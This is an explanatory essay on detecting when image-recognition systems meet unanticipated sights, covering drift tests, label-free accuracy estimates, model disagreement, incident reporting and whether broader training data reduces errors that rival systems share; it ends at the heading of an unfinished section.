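An alarm prevents harm only if the system can do something safer than act on its own answer. A phone that doesn't recognize a masked owner can ask for a passcode, and a hospital can have a doctor outline the tumor by hand. A car on a freeway has no equally safe choice, since braking suddenly or stopping in a lane can cause a crash. If a detector catches 60 percent of dangerous cases and the fallback works in half of those, together they prevent harm in only 30 percent of dangerous cases.

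The harm from false alarms also depends on what happens when the system refuses to answer. In the example with the pattern in 0.1 percent of images, there are about 83 false alarms for every real one. Refusing to answer is worthwhile only if acting on a wrong answer does more than 83 times as much harm as an unnecessary refusal. That may well be true when a doctor can check a scan in a minute. It's less likely to be true for a car. A detector that checked ten images a second with a 5 percent false alarm rate would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. The software could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, but one harmless oddity in view could trigger all of them.

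A common sight can also overload a fallback that works well when alarms are rare. Suppose an airport gate normally sends 5 percent of passengers to an officer because of false alarms. If 20 percent of passengers start wearing something new and the detector catches 60 percent of them, the gate will send 16 percent of all passengers to officers, and the airport will need about three times as many officers.

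## What can monitoring across many images catch, and how soon?

Counting a detector's alarms can reveal a new pattern even when most of them are false and no single alarm looks unusual. In the example of a million images a day, a pattern in 0.1 percent of images adds 550 alarms to the usual 50,000. Chance usually changes the daily total by only a few hundred, so an increase of 550 starts to look unusual.

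Counting the system's answers can help even when the detector misses the pattern. Suppose a system confidently labels everyone in a rain cape "tent", so the detector never responds. If "tent" is normally 1 answer in 1,000 and capes start to appear in 1 of every 50 images, the system gives that answer 21 times as often as before. The count shows the change, even though each answer looks ordinary, because the mistakes all add to one rare answer. If a car's software instead fails to detect people in capes at all, it reports somewhat fewer pedestrians, which could just as well mean that fewer people were out walking.

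### How many images does it take?

When a share p of images shows the pattern, the detector's alarm rate rises from a to

a + p × (d − a)

where a is the false alarm rate and d the detection rate. Over n independent images, the measured rate varies by chance with a standard error of about √(a × (1 − a) ÷ n). If the operator reacts once the rate is three standard errors above normal, the rise reaches that level after

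n = 9 × a × (1 − a) ÷ (p × (d − a))²

images. The table gives the result for a detector with 5 percent false alarms and 60 percent detection.

| Images with the pattern | Images needed | At 1,000,000 images a day | At 200 images a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,400,000 | 34 hours | 19 years |
| 1% | 14,000 | 20 minutes | 10 weeks |
| 10% | 140 | 12 seconds | 17 hours |

Detecting a pattern that is one tenth as common takes 100 times as many images, because its frequency, p, is squared. A large online service could therefore notice a fairly rare sight in a day or two, while a small hospital might never notice it.

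These delays are somewhat optimistic. At the stated number of images, the expected rise only just reaches the limit, so by chance the measured rate stays below it about half the time. To be about 98 percent sure of crossing it, the operator needs nearly three times as many images. With a detection rate of 26 percent, which is more realistic for a sight that resembles familiar ones, the numbers in the table grow about sevenfold. If the detector flags the pattern no more often than it flags familiar images, the alarm rate never rises.

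With the limit set at three standard errors, an operator who checks once a day would get a false alert about once every two years, provided the normal alarm rate is known and stays the same. Snow, a new camera or longer nights could change that rate without causing any recognition mistakes.

### Why video takes longer

The calculation assumes that each image gives independent evidence. Successive video frames don't, because they show almost the same scene. If each scene contributes m frames and r is the correlation between alarms on frames of one scene, then n frames are worth only about

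n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent images. With 100 frames per scene and a correlation of 0.9, it takes about 90 frames to equal one independent image. The 14,000 images needed for a pattern with a 1 percent share become about 1.3 million frames.

An operator who overlooks this will also get many false alerts. The true standard error is about 9.5 times the calculated one, so the alarm rate would exceed the limit by chance in more than a third of checks. Counting each scene once removes most of the problem, but scenes can also be related, for example when a hundred cars from one fleet pass the same roadworks.

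### Comparing old images with new ones

A drift test uses more information than the alarm rate, which reduces each image to a yes or no. It compares a set of reference images with a set of recent ones and calculates how often a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance if both sets came from the same distribution.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, made an early comparison of such tests. Images contain too many pixels for most statistical tests to work well, so the researchers first reduced each image to a few numbers. In the most successful version, these were a classifier's probabilities for its ten categories. For each category, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then measures

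Z = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

where F(z) is the share of images to which the classifier gives a probability of z or less. If 90 percent of the old images have a "tent" probability of 1 percent or less, but only 75 percent of the new ones do, Z is at least 0.15. Because ten tests have ten chances to give a false alarm, each must pass a limit ten times as strict, 0.5 percent instead of 5 percent.

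The researchers altered sets of small pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects, for instance by adding noise, rotating the pictures or removing those of one category. With 50 new pictures, the test on classifier outputs detected 47 percent of the changes, while a test on raw pixels detected 26 percent. With 10,000 pictures, the rates were 79 and 72 percent. The table shows the output test's results for different shares of altered pictures.

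| New pictures altered | Detected with 50 pictures | With 1,000 | With 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 52% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 61% | 84% | 86% |

These figures average over strong and very slight alterations, which partly explains why the test often missed a change affecting 1,000 of 10,000 images. In the alarm calculation, 140 images were enough to detect a pattern with the same 10 percent share, but only because the detector already caught 60 percent of pattern images. The researchers also left closely related images, such as those in a stream, for later work.

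A drift test also responds to harmless changes. In this study, it detected a difference between the training and test pictures of a standard digit collection, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. To judge whether a change does harm, Rabanser and colleagues trained another classifier to tell old pictures from new ones. They then took the pictures it most confidently classified as new and compared the original system's answers on them with the correct labels. This required 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than checking the full sample would have. If rain capes caused the change, the selected pictures would probably show them, so a person looking at the pictures could identify the cause.

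### Chest X-rays before and after COVID-19

Most evidence on drift tests comes from artificial changes. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examined a natural one, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 arrived at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. A classifier checked each X-ray for 14 conditions. A drift test that combined image features with the classifier's outputs detected the first wave of the disease and its end, each after a delay.

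The classifier's average AUROC, which measures how well it ranked patients with a condition above those without, hardly changed. An operator who tracked only this score would have missed the arrival of a new disease. The classifier may still have ranked patients well for the 14 listed conditions, but the score doesn't measure failures to recognize an unlisted one. In other experiments, scores for single conditions changed more than the averages did, so it helps to track them separately.

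Sample size severely limited the test. With samples of 500 X-rays, it never detected an increase in the share of male patients, and with 4,000 it detected a 40 percent increase. Kore and colleagues point out that a small provider may take months to collect 4,000 X-rays. Sensitivity also varied in ways they couldn't explain. With 4,000 X-rays, a 5 percent increase in patients aged 18 to 35 triggered an alert, but for patients over 65 it took a 30 percent increase.

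An operator can react sooner by updating a running total after each image instead of waiting for a full batch. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026), Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues used this method, called a cumulative sum chart, on two commercial chest X-ray tools at two British hospital trusts. Suppose a tool normally reports a finding on 10 percent of X-rays, and the operator wants to know if the odds of a report have doubled, which would raise the share to about 18.2 percent. Each positive result then adds log(0.182 ÷ 0.10), or about 0.60, to the total, and each negative one subtracts about 0.10. The total tends to fall at the normal rate and rise if the odds double. The operator gets an alert when the total crosses a limit, which the researchers set by simulation to keep false alarms at about 5 percent.

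The study replayed old X-rays through the monitoring platform to simulate routine use. Both tools' outputs stayed stable for most findings, and most of the unusual images had quality problems that staff could correct. The study therefore shows that hospitals can run such a monitor, but offers little evidence that it would catch a dangerous change. The team included staff of the company that makes the platform. The results on images and outputs come from only one trust, because the other extracted its data after the platform's 30-day storage period had ended. A real operator might lose evidence the same way if a pattern took more than 30 days to notice.

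### Estimating accuracy without labels

Drift tests can detect a change without measuring how many mistakes it causes, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate a system's accuracy from unlabeled images.

The simplest estimate of accuracy on new images is the system's average confidence. If the highest class probability averages 92 percent over those images, the estimated accuracy is 92 percent. This estimate is unreliable when the system is confident about its mistakes. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose using a confidence threshold instead. Using familiar images with known answers, the operator sets the threshold so that the share of images below it equals the system's error rate on them. If the system got 800 of 10,000 familiar images wrong, the threshold lies just above the 800th-lowest confidence.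 If 15 percent of new images fall below that threshold, the estimated accuracy is 85 percent.

Another estimate of a model's error rate uses how often two models disagree. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks of the same design on the same pictures, changing only the random starting values or the order of the pictures. Each network's error rate was typically 1 to 1.3 times the share of new pictures on which the two disagreed. This closeness is surprising, because the disagreement rate could have been anywhere from zero, if the networks made identical mistakes, to twice the error rate, if they never erred on the same picture.

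The disagreement rate and the error rate match if the networks as a group are calibrated, meaning that the share of networks choosing an answer equals the chance that it is right. For example, if 70 percent of networks label a picture "cat" and 30 percent label it "dog", two random networks disagree on it with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42 percent. If the group is calibrated, 70 percent of such pictures show cats and 30 percent show dogs, so a random network errs with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, also 42 percent.

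In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) object that checking calibration on new images requires labels, which the method was supposed to avoid. They also found that calibration gets worse as the networks disagree more, so the estimate becomes less trustworthy when it would matter most.

Garg and colleagues measured how far each estimate was from the true accuracy. The table gives the average error in percentage points. For thresholded confidence, it shows the version that uses all the class probabilities.

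| Training categories and new pictures | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, pictures collected differently | 6.0 | 0.8 | 6.2 |
| Living things, same varieties in altered pictures | 10.5 | 4.2 | 9.9 |
| Living things, new varieties | 26.1 | 11.4 | 23.5 |
| Non-living things, same varieties in altered pictures | 16.1 | 10.3 | 16.6 |
| Non-living things, new varieties | 29.9 | 18.3 | 29.6 |

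The rows with new varieties come closest to an unanticipated common pattern, since the classifier was trained on the category but not on that form of it. All three methods did worst on these rows. An estimate that is off by 18 points could easily be too inaccurate to distinguish a useful system from a dangerous one.

Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can work for every kind of change. If "tent" answers suddenly become common, a festival may have brought more tents to town, or rain may be causing the system to mistake other things for tents. When the system's numbers look the same in both cases, telling them apart requires labels or an assumption about what has changed.

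### When models agree on a wrong answer

For two systems with error rates e₁ and e₂,

disagreement = e₁ + e₂ − J − S

where J is the joint failure rate and S the share of images on which both give the same wrong answer. Shared mistakes therefore lower the disagreement rate, and identical ones lower it most.

Suppose two systems each fail on 1 percent of ordinary images, independently and with different wrong answers. They disagree on 1.99 percent of images. Rain capes then appear in 2 percent of images, and both systems label every cape a tent. Each system's error rate rises to 2.98 percent, but their disagreement rate falls to 1.95 percent. An operator watching only the disagreement rate would conclude that accuracy had improved slightly. If one system labeled every cape a tent and the other labeled every cape a bird, the disagreement rate would rise to 3.95 percent, a clear warning.

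Disagreement between networks tracks error better when a change makes pictures harder in general and the networks make different mistakes. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on photographs, artworks, cartoons or sketches and tested them on the other styles. With pretrained networks, the disagreement rate roughly matched the error rate for most combinations. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

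Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use many models at once, which avoids the assumption that disagreement equals error. For each pair of models, they plotted agreement on new images against agreement on familiar ones. For many kinds of change, the points fell close to a line:

Φ⁻¹(new) = a × Φ⁻¹(familiar) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is a standard rescaling of percentages that straightens the relation. The models' accuracies lay on almost the same line, so an operator can find a and b from agreement alone and use them to predict accuracy. On pictures with artificial fog, the agreement line had a = 0.87 and b = −0.24. For a model with 95 percent accuracy on clear pictures, the agreement line predicts 88 percent in fog, and the line fitted to actual accuracies gives 87 percent.

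When the points formed a clear line, the average error was between 0.3 and 3.9 percentage points. The error was larger, about 5 percentage points, on tissue images from the Camelyon17 collection and on camera-trap pictures of animals. In both cases the agreement points were widely scattered, so an operator could have seen that the estimate was unreliable. The method doesn't require dozens of separate models, since saved versions from one training run gave estimates nearly as good.

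This check might miss a mistake that all the models share. If every model labeled capes as tents, their agreement could stay on a straight line while their accuracy fell away from it. Baek and colleagues did not see this in their tests, but they do not claim that the relation always holds.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have not removed these limits. *ALSA* (2025) estimates a classifier's accuracy from the pattern of its logits. On two newly collected versions of CIFAR-10, the better of its two variants was off by 1.2 and 0.6 points, while thresholded confidence was off by 1.3 and 4.6. Both variants did worse than thresholded confidence on artificially damaged images.

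Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, compared 52 ImageNet classifiers by effective dimension, which describes how many directions a network's internal values spread across. Calculating it requires no labels, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.75 after adjusting for model size. But a measure that correlates with accuracy across models may not show when a single model starts to fail.

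Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, tried to predict failures before any new images arrive. They measured how many dimensions each category's features occupy on familiar images, and how efficiently the network uses them to separate categories. Low values suggest that a network has specialized too narrowly in its training categories. They then compared two published versions of each network on nine image collections with other categories, such as flowers and cars, training a new final stage each time. Choosing by the geometric measures gave the better version in 92 of 126 comparisons (73 percent), while choosing the version with higher ImageNet accuracy would have been right in only about a third.

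But for the two largest networks, the measures were right in only 5 of 18 comparisons. They also didn't predict performance on damaged pictures of familiar categories. Ordinary test accuracy predicted that best. The method may help a developer choose a backbone, but it can't detect problems during use because it doesn't use incoming images.

### Spot checks, complaints and incident reports

The most direct way to find mistakes is to label a random sample of images. In the rain cape example, where the error rate rises from 1 to 2.98 percent, the rise reaches three standard errors after about 230 labeled images. The alarm count would need about 3,500 unlabeled images. At a minute per label, labeling the 230 images takes about four hours. But if only 0.1 percent of images showed a cape, the check would take about 91,000 labels, or 1,500 hours.

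| Evidence | Cost | Delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled random sample | Staff time for every image | Until the right answer is available | Rare patterns, and mistakes the labelers also make |
| User complaints | Low at first | Until users notice and staff connect their complaints | Mistakes users don't notice, and users who give up |
| Incident reports | An investigation of each case | Until someone establishes the cause | Mistakes that caused no visible harm, and successes |

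For some tasks, the right answer isn't known until later. Kore and colleagues note that a patient's diagnosis or outcome may take days, weeks or months. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, suggests using the radiologist's final report as a substitute. This requires no extra work because the report already exists, but the radiologist may have seen the software's answer before writing it. When Luis and colleagues had staff accept or reject the tools' answers over three months, agreement rose at one of the two trusts. The researchers suspect that readers had begun to trust the software too much. If so, using radiologists' reports to check a tool would make it look more accurate as its users became less careful.

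Users mostly complain about mistakes that inconvenience them, so they will rarely report a passport gate's false matches. Luis and colleagues describe informal feedback and incident reports as inconsistent and likely to miss gradual changes. Incident reports can be slow even when an event is obvious. For example, Waymo began to correct its school bus fault 44 days after the first known event. Incident reports also leave out the system's successes, so they don't provide an error rate.

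### When one cause triggers many alarms

A review team that can handle scattered alarms may fall behind when a common sight appears that the system was not trained for. Suppose a system receives 10,000 images a day and its detector flags 500 of them, all false alarms. Five reviewers can each check 120 images a day, or 600 in total, so they keep up. Then rain capes begin to appear in 10 percent of images, and the detector flags 60 percent of those. It now raises 1,050 alarms a day, 600 for capes and 450 for other things, so the backlog grows by 450 a day. After five days, it stands at 2,250 images. If reviewers work in order of arrival, a new alarm then waits almost four days, even if it is about something more urgent than capes.

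Recognizing the pattern takes far less work than clearing the queue. If a reviewer looked at 20 randomly chosen alarms from the first day, about 11 would show capes. Software could then group similar images so one reviewer could handle hundreds together. Grouping works for images that need a label, but less well for alarms that need separate decisions, such as whether to admit each of 600 travelers. San Francisco's power cut in December 2025 posed this kind of problem because each stopped car might have needed its own instructions.

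### Who can see failures across companies?

A company can normally count only its own system's mistakes, but a customer with two suppliers can compare both systems' answers. In the study by Luis and colleagues, one platform received both X-ray tools' answers, but the researchers did not match the tools' findings with each other. For any type of finding that both tools report, each hospital could count the X-rays flagged by both tools, only the first, only the second, and neither. It could share these four totals without sharing any patient's images. With labels for a sample of the X-rays, it could also estimate the joint failure rate.

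Public tests can compare many more systems. NIST showed within months that masks made nearly every face recognition algorithm it tested less accurate, and the HAPI audit's records showed joint failures among commercial services. But testers have to think of a sight before they can test systems on it. NIST drew masks on photographs because it already knew that people were wearing them.

Mandatory reports can reveal sights that no tester thought of. All carmakers must report safety defects to NHTSA, which in 2021 also began to require reports of certain crashes involving automated driving. Waymo publicly disclosed in its defect reports that its cars had trouble with gates, chains and ramp-closure signs. A regulator can also look for the same problem at several companies, as NHTSA's 2026 letter to driverless car developers about emergency scenes suggests. However, crash reports miss events without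 a collision, such as Waymo's school bus incidents.

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems across many companies and uses. It includes several wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false matches by face recognition software. Many of its entries come from news coverage, which tends to focus on dramatic cases and seldom includes the original images. Without those images, nobody can check whether another company's software would have made the same mistake. If companies shared the images after an incident, rivals could test their own systems on them before their customers encountered the same scene.

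## Does broader training data remove the shared errors?

If rival companies trained their systems on the same pictures of a sight they all miss, the systems would probably become more alike, but they could still fail together less often. Suppose two systems each miss 60 percent of people in rain capes, and their errors are independent, so 36 percent of these people go undetected by both. Both companies then train on the same cape pictures, after which both systems miss the same 15 percent. Their errors on capes are now identical, but the share that both miss has fallen by more than half.

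Two systems can't both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong. Once either company gets its error rate below the old joint failure rate, joint failures must fall, however similar the systems have become. Using the same pictures still makes joint failures more common than they would otherwise be. If the errors had stayed independent, the two systems would now miss the same cape only about 2 percent of the time.

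### Is it the pictures or the training method?

Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on the second test set that Recht and colleagues built, while OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6. CLIP differed from those models in the amount of training data (400 million pictures), the use of captions instead of labels, and the training method. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested which of these differences explained the smaller drop in accuracy.

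They compared models by effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the unusual test − accuracy expected from the ImageNet score

Effective robustness is the difference between a model's accuracy on a second test and the accuracy expected from a line fitted to models trained on ImageNet. If such models typically score 75 percent on ImageNet and 63 percent on the second test, a CLIP model that scores 75 and 69 percent has an effective robustness of 6 points.

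To isolate the effect of captions, the researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained some networks to match the photographs with this text, as CLIP does, and others to assign ImageNet's labels to the same photographs. The two groups were about equally robust on most tests, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP.

In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues kept CLIP's kind of pictures but removed most of the language. They trained a network on 14.8 million Flickr photographs without captions, then taught it ImageNet's categories using the 1.7 million photographs whose title or description named exactly one category. The network scored 35.7 percent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 percent on unusual tests. A CLIP model trained on the same photographs with captions scored 37.9 and 19.9 percent. The network's effective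 robustness was similar to CLIP's.

Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training pictures. Earlier studies had already ruled out the size of the training set, because training on a random subset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Fang's experiments support the conclusion well for familiar categories shown as sketches, as artworks or from odd angles, but they don't test new kinds of object.

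Effective robustness is also an incomplete guide to joint failures. When the researchers varied the wording CLIP uses to describe each category, some versions raised effective robustness only by making the model much less accurate overall. A buyer should therefore check both the error rate on unusual pictures and how far it exceeds the error rate on ordinary ones.

### When a mixture is worse than its best part

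If the pictures matter most, combining many sources might help. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Quality Not Quantity*, using pictures and text from Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock photograph site Shutterstock and two broader web collections. They trained CLIP models of the same design, each on a single source, so that the models differed mainly in their training data.

No training data source was best on every test. Models trained on Shutterstock images did best on sketches, while those trained on Reddit images had the highest effective robustness for objects in unusual positions and surroundings.

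The researchers then combined 7.5 million pairs from Flickr with 7.5 million from LAION, one of the web collections. The resulting models' robustness was between that of models trained on 15 million pairs from each source alone. Training on all 30 million pairs gave the same intermediate robustness.

A simplified mathematical model offers an explanation. It represents each collection by a direction, the one that best separates two categories of picture. Training on a mixture teaches a classifier the average of the sources' directions. On rescaled accuracies, the line that relates familiar and unusual tests then has

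slope = (cos(angle to unusual test) × r₂) ÷ (cos(angle to familiar test) × r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ describe how clearly the categories separate in each test. Suppose r₁ and r₂ are equal, and the two tests' directions are 60 degrees apart. A source that points in the familiar test's direction gives a slope of 0.5. A source halfway between the tests gives a slope of 1, which means no loss of accuracy on the unusual test. An equal mixture of the two sources gives about 0.73. The number of pictures doesn't appear in the formula, so adding more from the same source moves a model along its line without changing the slope.

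A larger collection can raise accuracy on both tests while the slope gets worse, so this result doesn't mean that adding pictures causes more mistakes. The dilution matters most when a company can train on only a fixed number of pictures, because each picture from one source then displaces one from another. Even so, a company that doesn't know which unusual sight will come up can't know which source will be best for it, and a mixture at least avoids relying entirely on the worst one.

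Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing each source separately before adding it. They also found a way to predict a new source's effect without training a model on the combined data. Averaging the outputs of a model trained on the old collection and one trained on the new source gives about the same effective robustness as training one model on both.

### Household photographs from 404 homes

Dollar Street, the collection that DeVries and colleagues used to test commercial services, later became training data too. *The Dollar Street Dataset*, by Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues, describes a version with 38,479 pictures of 289 household topics in 63 countries. Photographers visited 404 homes, spent up to a day in each, and worked through a list of things to photograph. The collection could therefore include ordinary objects, such as a bucket, even if nobody had thought them worth posting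 online.

According to MLCommons, which maintains the collection, five standard models trained on existing data recognized 57 percent of objects from high-income homes and 18 percent from lower-income ones. Fine-tuning, or further training a finished model on a smaller collection, raised accuracy to at least 70 percent for every income group. IEEE Spectrum (2023) reports seven models rather than five, and gives the 70 percent figure for only one design, ResNet.

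MLCommons calls the gain "50% or more", which must mean percentage points, because a rise from 18 to 70 percent is 52 points and almost quadruples the share of objects recognized. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues claim an improvement of "as much as 65%". Harvard SEAS's *neural network trained using diverse dataset outperforms conventionally trained* (2023) describes this improvement as recognizing objects 65 percent more frequently, which would be a relative gain. But that would raise 18 percent only to about 30 percent. If MLCommons' figures are right, the 65 percent is probably in points as well.

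A gain this large must reduce joint failures. Two systems that each recognize 18 percent of objects are both wrong on at least 64 percent of them. If fine-tuning raises both to 70 percent, they are both wrong on at most 30 percent, even if they fail on the same objects.

Some of the gain may come from learning Dollar Street's labels. In homes where people brush their teeth with a hand, a picture of the hand can be labeled "toothbrush". A model that learns this will score higher without getting better at recognizing toothbrushes. *Culture Affordance Atlas* adds a separate label for the visible object, which would make it easier to measure how much of the gain comes from better recognition. The test pictures also came from the same project as the training pictures, so the gain on pictures of other poor homes could be smaller.

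### A hundred billion pictures

A company might try to get the same benefit by gathering more of the web. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion image-text pairs. The smaller sets were random samples of the largest. Every model processed 100 billion examples in total, with pictures from the smaller sets repeated more often. This separates the effect of new pictures from that of longer training.

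The table gives the error rates of the largest model. GeoDE is a collection of everyday objects photographed in six world regions.

| Task | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Name objects in ImageNet | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Find the caption for a COCO photograph | 42.0% | 42.5% |
| Guess where a Dollar Street picture was taken | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| Guess the region of a GeoDE picture | 47.6% | 44.7% |
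| Name well-known landmarks | 40.1% | 38.8% |
| Name objects in Dollar Street | 48.6% | 47.4% |
| Name objects in GeoDE | 4.9% | 4.8% |

Increasing the training data from 10 to 100 billion pairs produced no statistically significant improvement across the common benchmarks, which mostly reflect Western content. The improvement on culturally varied tasks was significant, and the researchers conclude that collections of this size are vital for building inclusive systems. But most of that improvement was in guessing where a picture was taken. The gain in naming objects, which a phone must do to recognize soap, was about one point. A medium-sized model's error rate at naming Dollar Street objects rose slightly, from 48.1 to 49.0 percent.

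With the larger collection, the largest model's accuracy on pictures from the poorest homes rose only from 33.9 to 34.1 percent, while its accuracy for the richest homes was about 66 percent. Adding ninety billion pairs helped far less than fine-tuning on fewer than 40,000 chosen pictures, although the two studies used different models and the fine-tuned one had learned Dollar Street's own labels. One possible reason is that the extra pictures come with the same kinds of captions, which seldom mention ordinary things.

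### What a quality filter throws away

Web pictures often come with useless text, so many developers use a trained model to discard picture-text pairs that don't seem to match. Wang and colleagues compared a model trained on 5 billion English pairs chosen by CLIP with one trained on an unfiltered English sample of the same size. After 30 billion training examples, the model trained on filtered data had a slightly lower error rate on ImageNet, 23.9 percent versus 24.3. But it made more errors on Dollar Street pictures. Its error rate was 82.8 percent versus 72.5 in guessing where they were taken, and 51.4 percent versus 49.4 in naming the objects.

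The researchers conclude that filtering removes cultural variety. Their results support this for guessing locations but are mixed for naming objects. A second filter, based on another model, made location guesses even worse but lowered the error rate in naming Dollar Street objects to 47.1 percent.

Such a filter can also become a hidden component that many systems share. The makers of LAION used CLIP to score how well each picture matched its text, and dropped pairs that scored below a fixed threshold. If CLIP doesn't recognize a guide cane, it may give a low score to a picture of one, even with a correct caption, and the picture is lost. Companies that filter their own web pictures with the same model could all lose the same sights. In Nguyen and colleagues' mathematical model, filtering can make a new classifier more robust, but no more robust on average than the model that did the filtering.

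### Collecting, generating and altering pictures

A company can also look for sights missing from its training data among the images its deployed systems receive. It might select images that an OOD detector flags, have people label them, and add them to the training data. Suppose rain capes appear in 1 of every 50 images, and the detector flags 60 percent of capes and 5 percent of everything else. Labeling 1,000 random images would yield about 20 capes, while labeling 1,000 flagged ones would yield about 200. If the detector overlooks capes, the company could instead select images whose predicted label has suddenly become common, such as "tent".

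The Dollar Street result shows how much chosen pictures can help, but photographers gathered those pictures on purpose. They also obtained signed consent and let families withdraw their pictures later, whereas a car or doorbell camera records people who never agreed to appear in training data. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of pictures can also reduce a model's effective robustness. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which it fell almost steadily during fine-tuning.

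Sometimes a company has the pictures it needs, but too few of them. Wang and colleagues trained models more often on examples in seven languages, raising those languages from 0.8 percent of the data combined to 1 percent each. The models became better at matching pictures with text in those languages and slightly worse in widely used ones. Repeating a few pictures too often could also make a system learn their accidental details.

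Developers can also make synthetic images of people in rain capes, by rendering a virtual scene or using an image generator, and control the color, angle and light. In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues wrote that nobody yet understood well how synthetic data affects robustness. Developers would still need enough examples of each concept, since Udandarao and colleagues found that accuracy depended on a concept's frequency with synthetic images too.

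Artificial pictures can also leave out details their maker didn't think of. NIST's digital masks, for example, left out a real mask's effect on camera exposure. If several companies use the same generator, and it draws every cape as an ordinary raincoat, their systems may all learn the same wrong appearance for a cape.

Augmentation is cheaper than collecting new pictures because it alters existing ones, for example by cropping them or changing their colors. These alterations don't add kinds of objects that the training pictures lack. Fang and colleagues examined several methods that train networks on altered copies of ImageNet's pictures. The methods differed in their alterations and in other ways, but all had little or no effective robustness. Augmentation can still help networks handle the change it imitates, but it sometimes makes them worse at handling another, as random color changes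 did in Idrissi and colleagues' study.

### Sights nobody thought to collect

All of these methods require someone to know what is missing, or at least to have received a picture of it. People can't deliberately collect examples of a pattern they don't anticipate, such as face masks before 2020.

One reply is that a broad collection contains many things nobody listed. If a sight appears in one of every billion web pictures, a collection of a billion has one example on average and about a 37 percent chance of having none. A collection of 100 billion has about 100. Given the log-linear relation between frequency and accuracy, those extra examples should help every system trained on such a collection, even if its developers never think about the sight. But no collection of any size contains examples of something that doesn't exist yet.

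The reply is hard to test properly because hardly anyone can prove that a sight is absent from millions of web pictures. Even when Udandarao and colleagues removed the training pictures most similar to their tests, the model had still seen the same objects in other pictures. Pictures taken after a model's training come closest to a real test. In *TiC-CLIP*, OpenAI's models lost little accuracy with age on ImageNet's categories but more on recent captions, especially those that mentioned COVID-19. Broad training seems to carry over to newer pictures of familiar things much better than to new things.

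Nguyen and colleagues found that the best source of training data depended on the test. Shutterstock helped most with sketches, perhaps because it sells drawings as well as photographs. If variety produced a general ability to handle the unexpected, we might expect one source to be best on most unusual tests. These results suggest instead that broader training data helps with an unlisted pattern largely when the collection happens to contain something like it.

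Two face recognition algorithms from before the pandemic remained among the best on masked faces, so a system can sometimes handle masks well without deliberate preparation. But nobody outside the companies that made these algorithms knows how many covered faces were in their training data.

So the reply is partly right. More data can raise accuracy on every kind of picture without changing which kinds are hardest, as Idrissi and colleagues found. If more data lowered the error rate on an unlisted pattern from 50 to 40 percent in two systems, and their errors on that pattern were independent, their joint failure rate would fall from 25 to 16 percent. That is an improvement, but both systems would still fail for many people.

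### When only one company corrects its system

After a new sight appears, a company can collect pictures of it and retrain its system. Its customers benefit, but its rivals' customers may not. Suppose three companies' systems each miss 60 percent of capes independently, so all three miss the same 21.6 percent. If one company cuts its rate to 15 percent, the share that all three miss falls to 5.4 percent, although only one system has improved. The other two still both miss the same 36 percent, and someone whose building uses either of them at its entrance is no better off.

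The correction may not spread because companies usually keep training data to themselves. Wang and colleagues' collection comes from public web pages, but Google doesn't release it. Wang and colleagues point out that others could gather similar pictures from the web, but others couldn't do the same for images from a company's own cars or cameras. Nguyen and colleagues note that CLIP and several of its best-known successors were also trained on internal collections.

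Rivals may also have no reason to work on the same mistake. In the audit of commercial services, only about a tenth of the mistakes that a service corrected were shared by both of its rivals. After masks became common, some developers cut their error rates by a factor of ten while others hardly improved.

Even when products share a backbone, correcting it doesn't automatically correct them, because any product that still uses the old version keeps the fault. If the backbone's maker retrains it on rain capes, the numbers it produces for every picture may change, so each company that uses it has to install the new version, retrain its own final stage and test the product again.

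Public data avoids some of these obstacles. Dollar Street's license lets anyone use the pictures in commercial products, so one team's work can improve many companies' systems. But those systems would also share the gaps in the collection, which has 4,704 pictures from India, 45 from Canada and none from Australia.

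## Can a differently trained system serve as a backup?

A buyer may want a backup trained on different pictures from the main system, so that each recognizes some of what the other misses. This works only if different training changes which images a system gets wrong, and if there is a way to find the right answer when the two disagree.

### Eighty-two models and a standard network

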